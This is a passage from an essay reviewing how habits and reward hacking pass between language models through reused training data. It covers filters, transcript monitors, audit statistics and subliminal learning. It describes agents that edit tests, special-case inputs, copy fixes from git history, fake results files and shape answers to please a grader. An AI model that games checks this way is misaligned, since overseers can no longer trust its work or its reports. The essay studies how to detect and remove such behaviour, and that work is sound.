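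An instruction like this leaves the trained habit in the weights. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a small experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut the rate to 26.2 percent. Without the fine-tuning, the model accepted none, with or without that prompt. Mentioning goblins is a much milder habit, but the ban probably also works only partially, and it applies only where OpenAI includes it.

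Little public evidence shows whether later models lost the habit. Wu and colleagues reviewed releases up to 1 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. They also point out that a model's weights can change while its name stays the same. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeats itself less. Counts of goblins or other tics should therefore be reported with a date as well as a model name.

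### Two causes that OpenAI did not separate

OpenAI names two ways the habit of using creature metaphors could have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Reinforcement learning under that prompt could have changed the model's behaviour everywhere, and supervised fine-tuning on reused outputs could have taught the habit again to the same model or a later one.

The evidence that the habit spread beyond the prompt is fairly direct, because the team watched mentions rise during training in samples without it. The role of the SFT data is less clear. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature examples, but not what share of the data they made up or how a model trained without them behaved. The Decoder wrote that a feedback loop had spread the habit to other modes, which goes further than the evidence. The examples could have fed such a loop, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish how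 much it contributed.

GPT-5.5 might also have inherited the habit through its weights, if OpenAI trained the model from a checkpoint that already had the habit. OpenAI does not say where GPT-5.5's training started. Separating the causes would take at least four training runs from the same clean checkpoint, with and without the goblin-favouring reward and with and without creature words in the SFT data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, so a successor that didn't mention goblins would not show which fix had worked.

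### How far a habit spreads from its training prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers an explanation of why some habits stay attached to the prompt they were trained under while others spread. It proposes that a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads. Training under an unusual persona mostly changes the model's behaviour in that role.

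One experiment borrows directly from OpenAI's goblin case. The researchers had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 ordinary user questions under the first line of the Nerdy prompt plus an instruction to always include a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. One answer to a question about the time in Perth mentioned the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers then fine-tuned small models on these answers under 15 system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a prompt to play an amnesiac, and tested each model under the other prompts. They did the same for flattery, reward hacking and shorter reasoning, which brought the total to 120 fine-tuned models.

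A prompt's distance from the default was measured by comparing the model's average internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt. The further a training prompt was from the default, the less the habit spread beyond that prompt. The mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance predicts spread only roughly.

Swapping activations showed which part of the input the habit depended on. When the goblin habit had stayed local, replacing the activations at the system prompt with those of the untrained model removed much of it. When the habit had spread, replacing the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn was more effective. Those markers are the same in every conversation.

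On their own, the goblin results conflict with OpenAI's. The habit hardly spread after training under the first line of the Nerdy prompt, since the models' goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. It spread when the researchers first trained the model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again under another prompt. The table gives the share of answers with a goblin, averaged over three options for the second prompt.

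| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Under the second prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Second prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then second prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage had already put goblins into 46 percent of answers under other prompts, which accounts for much of the 68 percent in the last row. The second stage added the other 22 points, although its training had never used those prompts. Without the first stage, it had added almost nothing there. Once the habit was part of the model's default behaviour, further training in one role made it more common in every role.

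This suggests that OpenAI's two causes could strengthen each other. If some of the creature examples in an SFT set have no personality prompt, they put the habit into the default persona, and the effects of later RL under a prompt like Nerdy would then spread further. OpenAI has not said what prompts accompanied its creature examples, so this is speculation. The experiment was also extreme in that every training example mentioned a goblin.

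The researchers ran RL on coding problems where the model could supply its own test function, not on goblin metaphors. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, and it cheated on 49.8 percent of test problems. It also cheated on 41.8 percent with no system prompt and 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to reward hack. A programmer prompt on a coding task is probably close to the model's default behaviour, so this is weaker evidence about a persona as distinctive as Nerdy.

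Inoculation prompting worked well in Countdown-Code but poorly here. Without the note about the loophole, the model still cheated on 23 to 45 percent of problems, depending on the test prompt.

Developers can limit the spread by training the model to keep its original behaviour when there is no system prompt. When the researchers did this while teaching Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, and the rate under the training prompt did not fall. Mixing in the original model's ordinary answers worked equally well. Both methods need an original model without the habit, because otherwise they would preserve it.

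### Stray characters in DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek had a similar problem with a released model, though its cause is unknown. Users of DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, found stray Chinese characters in its output. *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reported that the character 极 ("extreme") often appeared in file paths and broke them. In a thread on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights, a user asked whether others had noticed the same character. Another thread there describes garbled output in complex tool calls.

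A month after the release, DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.1-Terminus, an update with fewer mix-ups between Chinese and English and "no more random chars". The model card makes the weaker claim that the update reduces mixed text and "occasional abnormal characters". Neither document gives a cause.

Contaminated fine-tuning data is a possible explanation, but this is conjecture. DeepSeek had reused model outputs for R1, and a check of the final answer would miss a stray character in the reasoning. Contamination explains the wrong characters in file paths less well, because they usually make a program fail, and a check that ran the code would have rejected the transcript.

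Other explanations are at least as plausible. DeepSeek models were mixing languages before V3.1. *SASFT* (2025), a paper on reducing unexpected language switching, cites GitHub and Reddit complaints about DeepSeek models switching to Chinese, particularly in longer responses. RL can also produce mixing even when the data does not contribute to it. DeepSeek delivered the fix as new weights for a model with the same structure, which suggests that the fault lay in the weights and not in the software running them. Pretraining, SFT and RL all remain possible sources.

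Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. V3.1 scored 84.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 74.8 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, while Terminus scored 85.0 and 74.9. OpenAI also says the goblins did not show up as a drop in any evaluation. In both cases, people reading the output noticed the problem first.

### Why one model's data makes the next resemble it

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this kind of inheritance is the normal result of current training methods. If the successful attempts that companies reuse as training data carry the earlier model's habits or goals, later models will tend to acquire them without anyone deciding that they should. The essay calls this direct inertia, to distinguish it from habits that persist because companies, users or the public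 resist change.

Forethought argues that these attempts can pass on a model's character as well as its skill. One objection is that developers select them because they succeed, so they should mostly pass on skill, and that data chosen to show particular attitudes is probably a small, well-tracked part of the total and easy to replace. Forethought answers with experiments in which student models picked up a teacher's tendencies from filtered text. It also draws on the persona selection model, the idea that training a model to give a certain reply teaches it to be the kind of character who would reply that way. By that reasoning, a model trained on an enormous quantity of its predecessor's answers learns a whole character from them.

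The essay describes a second route, through the public web. Models can learn from what people write about AI systems, so they might also learn from what people write about a particular model by name, though later training would probably weaken the effect. In this case, the news stories about GPT-5.5's goblins could end up in the pretraining data of OpenAI's later models, where a filter on SFT data would not remove them.

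Forethought expects that narrow, easily noticed behaviours won't be hard to change, because developers can write training data that counters them. It worries more about abstract attitudes and goals. The goblin metaphors are narrow and easy to notice, and OpenAI found remedies once it understood the cause. But even an easy fix can come too late for the next release, because model generations now overlap. The first count of the metaphors was in November 2025, and the cause became clear only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

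## Filters for fine-tuning data and what they miss

Developers who reuse a model's outputs usually filter them again after the pass-or-fail check. OpenAI filtered out creature words, and DeepSeek removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks. Developers also repeat the task's check under stricter conditions, or have a language model or a person read the transcript. All these filters miss some contaminated examples, and most also delete good ones.

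### Recall, false positives and the remaining share

If a fine-tuning set of 600,000 examples, about the size of DeepSeek's reasoning set, is 1 percent hacks, it contains 6,000 hacks and 594,000 clean examples. A filter with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate removes 5,400 hacks and 5,940 clean examples, leaving 600 hacks among 588,660 examples, or about 0.1 percent.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an example is a hack by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate). When false positives are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the reduction in those odds depends almost entirely on recall. The false-positive rate determines how much clean data the filter removes.

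| Hacks before | Recall | False-positive rate | Hacks left | Clean examples deleted | Share of hacks after | Hacks among deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 600 | 5,940 | 0.10% | 48% |
| 1% | 73% | 1% | 1,620 | 5,940 | 0.27% | 42% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 600 | 29,700 | 0.11% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 60 | 5,994 | 0.01% | 8% |

Cleaning gets harder as hacks get rarer. In the last row, the filter is as accurate as in the first, but more than nine in ten of the examples it deletes are clean.

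Nobody knows whether a hack rate of 0.1 percent is low enough to prevent cheating. Khalifa and colleagues saw heavy cheating after fine-tuning on data with 1.2 percent hacks and almost no cheating after removing all the hacks, but they tested no rates in between.

A filter's recall must also be measured on the hacks that reached the dataset. These hacks already passed the tests used in RL, so a filter that reruns the same tests will catch none of them.

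### Rules for the surface of the text

Filters that match patterns in the text take almost no compute and always give the same result on the same text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two. One deletes responses that repeat the same word sequences at great length, which some reasoning models do even when they reach the correct answer. The team found mass repetition in 0.1 percent of responses from Alibaba's QwQ. The other deletes any response in which at least 5 percent of the characters are Chinese, to keep the model reasoning in English.

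A 5 percent threshold for Chinese characters lets mild cases through, since a 10,000-character response can contain 499 of them and stay in the data. In Li, Xin and colleagues' tests of language mixing, only 0.38 percent of R1's text was in the wrong language, so a 5 percent limit on wrong-language text would probably have kept most of its mixed answers.

Rule-based filters for fine-tuning data are common. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes removing responses that were repetitive, incomplete or badly formatted, mixed languages inappropriately, or shifted abruptly in style. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes filtering responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to remove any that were too long for training, repeated themselves, called a tool, or lacked either the reasoning or a final answer.

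All these rules delete responses that visibly show a habit and keep other responses from the same model. A word list, such as OpenAI's for creature metaphors, also catches only the forms of a habit that someone has already noticed.

A pattern can also detect an exploit that requires a particular command, such as looking up a later fix in a project's Git history (its record of past changes), but ordinary programming uses the same commands. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team found that a model searched the project's history in 21 percent of its attempts at software tasks. The team had already removed the later commits that could reveal the fix, so a rule against these commands would have discarded those attempts for little benefit.

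### Qwen3's criteria for cold-start data

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains one of the more detailed published lists. The team first used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove questions whose answers were hard to verify and questions it could already answer without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining question. If it kept failing, human annotators assessed the responses. If at least one succeeded, the team removed responses that

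- gave a wrong final answer
- contained substantial repetition
- clearly relied on guesswork without adequate reasoning
- had a summary inconsistent with the reasoning
- mixed languages inappropriately or shifted in style
- looked too similar to questions in the validation set

The rules against guesswork and inconsistency cover cases that a final-answer check misses. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) gives an example of inconsistency from an RL-trained model whose outputs the researchers wanted to use as cold-start data. The model's reasoning arrived at 4, but its final answer was 3, which the dataset wrongly listed as correct. The researchers suspect reward hacking. Checking the response against the same answer key again would not have removed it, so they had another language model verify the data. A model trained on the verified examples did better than one trained on a random selection.

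The Qwen3 report doesn't explain how the team recognised guesswork or how many responses each rule removed. It also lists no rule against hard-coding outputs or tampering with tests, although some of the problems came with test cases instead of reference answers.

### Checking the result a second time

A stronger filter reruns the task's check in conditions the model could not influence. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes this for agents that repair software. The system applies only the agent's source code changes to a fresh copy of the original environment, then runs tests that the agent never had access to. Tests and settings that the agent altered in its own session have no effect on the score. This requires an extra environment and test run for every transcript, and someone has to write or find the held-out tests.

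When an exploit has to change a file, comparing that file with the original takes less work. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. On a set of problems where the model could edit the tests, 98.2 percent of the attempts that took a shortcut changed them. Comparing the tests with the originals would have found nearly all of these attempts, but none of the shortcuts on problems with read-only tests.

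Hidden tests catch many of the remaining shortcuts, but not all. Jiang and colleagues ran 12 hidden tests per problem, and 150 attempts on the read-only problems passed these tests despite taking a shortcut, such as special-casing the inputs.

Tests of the finished program cannot detect a copied solution, because the copied code is correct. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied fixes from a project's Git history, from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models, describes agents that installed a newer release of the program they were supposed to repair and read the fix there.

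The Qwen team measured pass rates for attempts that retrieved a solution or tampered with the tests, which lets us estimate the effect of rejection sampling. About 4.3 percent of attempts retrieved a solution, and 72.3 percent of those passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all attempts. Keeping only passing attempts would raise the share that retrieved a solution to about 5.2 percent. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.3 percent of the time, so their share would fall from 3.7 to 2.9 percent. The team had already closed the best-known leaks, which probably explains why tampering attempts passed so much less often.

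Developers try to remove leaked solutions before collecting transcripts. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a project to build fine-tuning data for software agents, found its teacher model looking up future commits. The researchers deleted all history after the date of each bug report, and the entire history for bugs they had inserted themselves. In a test on 100 tasks, the share of usable transcripts fell from 31 to 30 percent, so few of the earlier successes seem to have depended on the leak.

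Xiaomi's team used an agent to search each environment for exploits. The agent found many that had not appeared in training, and the team repeated the search and clean-up until it found no more. During the RL run that followed, the share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent. That figure excludes any hacks the audits missed.

### Having a language model read the transcript

A language model can judge how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for command-line coding agents, warns that reward hacking can contaminate SFT data. The model's developers use fixed rules and a language model with a written rubric to check the commands, tool outputs and submitted solution for signs of hacking, such as reading hidden tests or changing the evaluation script. They exclude confirmed hacks from training and can flag suspicious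 cases for review. They don't report how many transcripts they excluded or how often the audit was wrong. Reading all the data would also be expensive, because the SFT stages used more than 290 billion tokens.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can name the hacking commands in long transcripts. Its benchmark has 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research, each with at least one hack, such as training on the test data or writing a fake results file. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

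| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% |

Precision is the share of flagged commands that were hacks. These figures don't directly measure how well a model would filter data, because a filter only has to decide whether to keep each transcript, and it could delete the right one after flagging the wrong command. The benchmark also contains no clean transcripts, so it can't measure how many clean transcripts a model would delete.

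Long transcripts make false positives a serious problem. If a monitor wrongly flags one innocent command in 1,000, with independent errors, and developers delete every transcript with a flag, they would lose about 23 percent of clean transcripts with 264 commands. They would lose about 85 percent of those with 1,901 commands, the length of the benchmark's longest transcript.

Reading a model's internal activations can be much faster. Jiang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the states that Qwen3-8B computes while it writes code and combined them with simple features of the finished files. Given two attempts at the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, the combination scored the one with the shortcut higher 99.7 percent of the time and took 8 milliseconds. But the method needs access to the model that wrote the text and a large labelled dataset. Jiang and colleagues used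 133,009 attempts, and GPT-5.4 had labelled most of the collection they came from.

Even a capable judge needs the right evidence. The Qwen team found that judges that scored web pages from source code and screenshots rewarded length, and the model learned to write longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and used it to pick the best of four answers for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team does not report a fine-tuning run with the older judges, so part of the gain may come from selecting answers with any judge.

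New exploits also appear as a model improves, so a fixed filter gets worse over time. During RL, the Qwen team penalised attempts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. An AI reviewer periodically read new attempts and added any recurring exploit to the list. Without this monitor, an average of 28.6 percent of attempts on three benchmarks passed while using a listed exploit. With it, the average fell to 0.6 percent. Both figures include only exploits the monitor recognises, so any exploit missing from the list would be counted as a legitimate success.

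### Repairing examples instead of deleting them

Developers can also fix bad examples, as DeepSeek did when it translated mixed-language reasoning for R1's cold start. Xiaomi's team did this with cases of reward hacking, having the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and continue with the real task. The original mistake stays recognisable in the new text, followed by an explicit correction. The team added these examples to a training stage before SFT and reports that they improved alignment, but gives no figures.

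This approach keeps difficult tasks in the data and shows the model how to recover. It also requires generating and checking a new output for each example. If the corrected text still includes much of the reasoning that led to the hack, training makes that reasoning more likely along with the correction.

*SWE-Lego* offers a way around this for ordinary errors. It keeps the whole transcript as context but excludes the model's failed steps from the SFT loss, so the model learns how to continue after an error without learning to make it. This added about two percentage points to the final model's success rate. The paper uses the method for mistakes that produce an error message, such as a badly formed tool call. Applying it to hacks would require knowing exactly which commands to exclude, and the best models often got this wrong in the benchmark above. The steps after a successful hack would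 also still depend on the hack.

A simpler repair is to cut the example short. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), if the second answer in a conversation failed the quality check, the model's developers kept the conversation up to the first answer.

### Human review and the size of an audit

People can recognise problems that nobody has written a rule for, but they can read only a small part of a large dataset. *Act2See* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, describes a manual check of 100 examples after several automatic filters, and all 100 passed. That is good evidence against a common fault but weak evidence against a rare one. If 1 percent of the data were bad, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad examples 37 percent of the time.

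To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad example, a reviewer has to read n examples, where (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and q is the share of bad ones. For small q, n is about 3/q.

| Share of bad examples | Chance that 100 examples include none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

After the filter in the first calculation, 0.1 percent of the examples were hacks, so an audit would have to cover about 3,000 examples. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work, and a million-character transcript would take far longer than ten minutes to review. Auditing 3,000 examples is enough only if reviewers recognise every hack. If they notice only half, the audit would have to cover about 6,000.

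Finding one hack does not give a useful estimate of how many there are. If a sample of 3,000 examples contains three hacks, the true share could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.3 percent. Estimating a share of 0.1 percent with a standard error of about a fifth of that share requires finding roughly 25 hacks, which means reading about 25,000 examples.

Reviewers can find problems sooner by reading the examples most likely to contain them. The Qwen team gave priority to attempts that had passed or had set off the monitor. This is a good way to discover new exploits, but such a sample contains a higher share of hacks than the whole dataset, so developers need to correct for the selection when they estimate how common hacks are.

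Measuring a filter's recall is harder still, because it requires a collection of known hacks. If 1 percent of examples naturally contain hacks, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 examples to collect 100 hacks. Li, Jin and colleagues found too few natural cases, so they made 128 of their 169 examples by inserting hacks into honest transcripts. Recall on inserted hacks may differ from recall on hacks a model produces on its own.

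### Why hard prompts lose the most

Even a perfect filter changes which problems the next model learns from. In the invented example from the section on rejection sampling, drawing 16 samples per prompt gave a passing answer for about 63 percent of the hard prompts, but 84 percent of those answers were hacks. Deleting every hack leaves examples for only 10 percent of the hard prompts and cuts the hard prompts' share of the dataset from 38 to 9 percent.

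The order of filtering and selection matters. If developers filter all the passing samples before choosing one, any honest solution survives, and 14 percent of the hard prompts keep an example. Raising that share back to 63 percent would take about 103 samples per prompt instead of 16.

A monitor's false positives probably fall mostly on hard prompts, as with rules against language mixing. In *SWE-Lego*, tasks with longer transcripts had much lower success rates, and longer transcripts give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

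One remedy is to keep honest attempts that partly succeeded. *SWE-Lego* removed about 500 low-quality successes, including transcripts in which the agent had changed the tests, and the trained model's success rate rose from 40.4 to 41.0 percent. It then added 4,000 failed transcripts in which the agent had at least found the right file, and the rate rose to 42.2 percent. Both gains are small and may be partly due to chance. Failed transcripts also need their own filter, because an agent may have tried to cheat and failed. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at recognising failed ones where the tests were editable.

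### Separating the hacked part of a learned reward

All the filters above need an outside standard for a good example. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often have only a learned reward model, which the trained model may have exploited. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the learned reward into a legitimate part and a hacked part, then using the split to choose fine-tuning data from the model's own answers.

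The method starts by reconstructing the reward from the model's behaviour. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the RL-trained model and four from the same model before RL, and trains a network to give the RL-trained model's answer the highest score. The score approximates log(p_after / p_before) plus a constant for each prompt, where p_after and p_before are the answer's probabilities after and before RL, so it measures what RL made more likely. In tests with known reward models, the reconstructed and real scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

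A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the score into a sum of contributions from many features, each of which is active in only some answers. Beigi and colleagues then measure each feature's contribution on a small set of known hacks. They assign a feature to the hacked part if its contribution there raises the score and is more than two standard deviations above its average. All other features make up the clean part. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 hacked features, covering habits such as restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats.

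They tested several ways of using the split. The one closest to rejection sampling draws a number of answers from the RL-trained model for each prompt and scores each one as

clean part − η × hacked part

where η sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the highest-scoring answer, provided that its hacked part is below a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the answers kept. This works only because the model does not cheat every time.

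In one test, the original model refused 23.4 percent of harmless requests, and the model after this fine-tuning refused 11.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent after a further round of RL with the same penalty. In a test with a known true reward, fine-tuning reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.71, while RL reduced it to 0.41. Beigi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning gives about 80 percent of RL's benefit for half the computation.

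The method still needs 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like. The exploits in these experiments were habits of style, such as long answers and needless refusals, and the researchers did not try the method on tampered tests or copied solutions. Prompts on which the model always cheats would again drop out of the data. The fine-tuning also starts from the RL-trained model, so exploits that the labelled examples don't cover could remain in its weights.

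## What models learn from data with every exploit removed

In Countdown-Code, removing every hack from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero. But that data came from o4-mini, which seldom cheated. When the data comes from a model that is inclined to cheat, training on even its honest answers can make a new model cheat more.

### Honest answers written under a prompt that encouraged cheating

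In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini and published the results in a forum post. They gave the model simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for that input. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28 percent of its answers were hacks.

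The researchers then drew ten answers per problem, picked an honest one where they could, and discarded any hacks that remained. A language model judged which answers were hacks. The final set had only 146 examples, so the researchers could also read many of them, and they removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these examples. The first was trained on each answer together with the prompt that had produced it, which included an instruction to pass the tests at any cost. The second was trained on the same answers with that instruction removed from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than the original model, as one would expect after training on honest answers. The second hacked significantly more than the original, although its training data contained no hacks.

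The researchers also trained on hacks alone. Training on honest answers without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on pure hacks with the prompt. One reader called this comparison unfair because a model that sees the prompt during training can learn to hack only when told to. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the main result, which compares the second copy with the untrained model.

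### How the honest answers carried the habit

The programs in the data contained no exploits, but the reasoning before them was often about the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it had to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers, and it saw that a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the mistake, then wrote the correct program. A model fine-tuned on this transcript learns the deliberation as well as the program, and because the encouraging prompt is left out of the fine-tuning data, it learns to deliberate this way by default.

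The researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to test whether the effect depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates of hacking, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it.

These results suggest that the data had two opposite effects. The honest endings make a model less likely to start a hack when it reaches a point where it might, while the reasoning makes it more likely to reach that point. The honest endings matter more in a model that already hacks often, because there is more hacking to correct, and the reasoning matters more in a model that seldom hacks.

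Readers also objected that the filter might have left mostly problems that don't lend themselves to hacking, so that the model learned to talk about tests where doing so made no difference. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias, but problems on which all ten were hacks still drop out. Several readers asked for a run on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would show directly whether the reasoning caused the effect. The researchers agreed this would be informative but had not done it. They had seen the effect in only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they did not think it explained why current frontier models hack.

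A checkpoint that has learned to hack during RL reasons about tests because of its weights, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so because of its prompt. If developers keep the hacking checkpoint's honest answers and fine-tune a checkpoint from before RL on them, the new model is in roughly the position of the copy that hacked more. It starts with a low hacking rate, and its data contains reasoning that its prompts don't call for. If developers instead fine-tune the RL checkpoint, the same data would probably reduce its hacking, as it did in GPT-4.1.

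Filtering out hacks during RL seems to work better. In another experiment, researchers used an exact monitor either to penalise hacks or to leave them out of the training updates. Both methods prevented hacking, and the models did at least as well as one trained without the loophole. The researchers applied the filter from the start, so the model probably never formed habits that could be passed on through its honest attempts.

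### Reasoning about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models also reason about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. The paper cites reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the paper's own example, a checkpoint had to produce a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

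That answer is visibly wrong because the grader's criteria differed from what the user wanted, but in most training tasks they match. A model that thinks "the hidden tests probably include an empty list" and then handles empty lists has written a better program. The answer passes every check for hacks because it isn't one, and the reasoning enters the fine-tuning data with it. Deleting every transcript that mentions tests would be a poor remedy, because competent programmers think about tests too.

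Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, a way of getting reward, from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

Written reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows whose preference the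 model follows. When they applied this test to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more. Their response to the other authorities changed comparatively little.

They also tested the measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. For one style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. RL that rewards hacks can therefore make a model much more sensitive to its grader on tasks with nothing to hack.

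Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 600,000 transcripts would include about 30,000 with this awareness, though some might show no sign of it in the text. Nobody has published a test of whether fine-tuning on such transcripts makes a new model more reward-seeking. The GPT-4o-mini experiment is the closest evidence that it could.

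### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits pass from one model to another through text that does not appear to mention them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

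A filter cannot find and remove the trait here because each example is an ordinary list of numbers. The trait must lie in small statistical differences between the teacher's numbers and those the student would have written. Nief and colleagues cite research by Schrodi and colleagues that located these differences at a few "divergent" tokens, where the teacher and student would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss stopped the student from acquiring the trait.

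*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's internal activations. According to the summary of this line of research in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a system prompt affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction. This vector changes the student's numbers only slightly but changes its answers about animals a great deal.

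The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the weights of the shared starting model and θ + δ those of the teacher, where δ is small. For an input x, the teacher's scores for the next token differ from the starting model's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) measures how each score responds to each weight. If the student starts at θ and trains on the teacher's samples, the average effect of a small step with learning rate η satisfies

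δ · (change in student's weights) ≈ η Σ (J(x)δ)ᵀ F(x) (J(x)δ) ≥ 0

F(x) is the covariance matrix of the predicted next token, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are, even if they are number sequences. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher did, J(x) is different and δ has no matching direction in the student's weights, so the calculation doesn't guarantee this.

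Even when the teacher and student share a starting model, the guarantee covers only small changes and unfiltered samples. It doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether it acquires a particular trait. A filter that removes hacks also changes what the student imitates, because it takes out the tokens where the teacher's hacking was most visible. It leaves the other differences, such as a preference for certain wordings or a focus on tests.

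### Restarting from the same base model

DeepSeek's training of R1 met the condition for subliminal learning, which is that the two models share a base. Dev2, which wrote most of the reasoning data, and Dev3, which was trained on it, both came from V3-Base, though RL had changed Dev2's weights. R1's distilled Qwen models had a different base, so hidden traits should have passed to them less easily.

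Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B but not in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which sets how many independent directions the fine-tuning can use. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Developers usually update all the weights when they fine-tune their main models, so this suggests the risk to those models is small.

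The prompt mattered just as much. The table shows how often a student trained with rank-32 LoRA named wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher. The untrained model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
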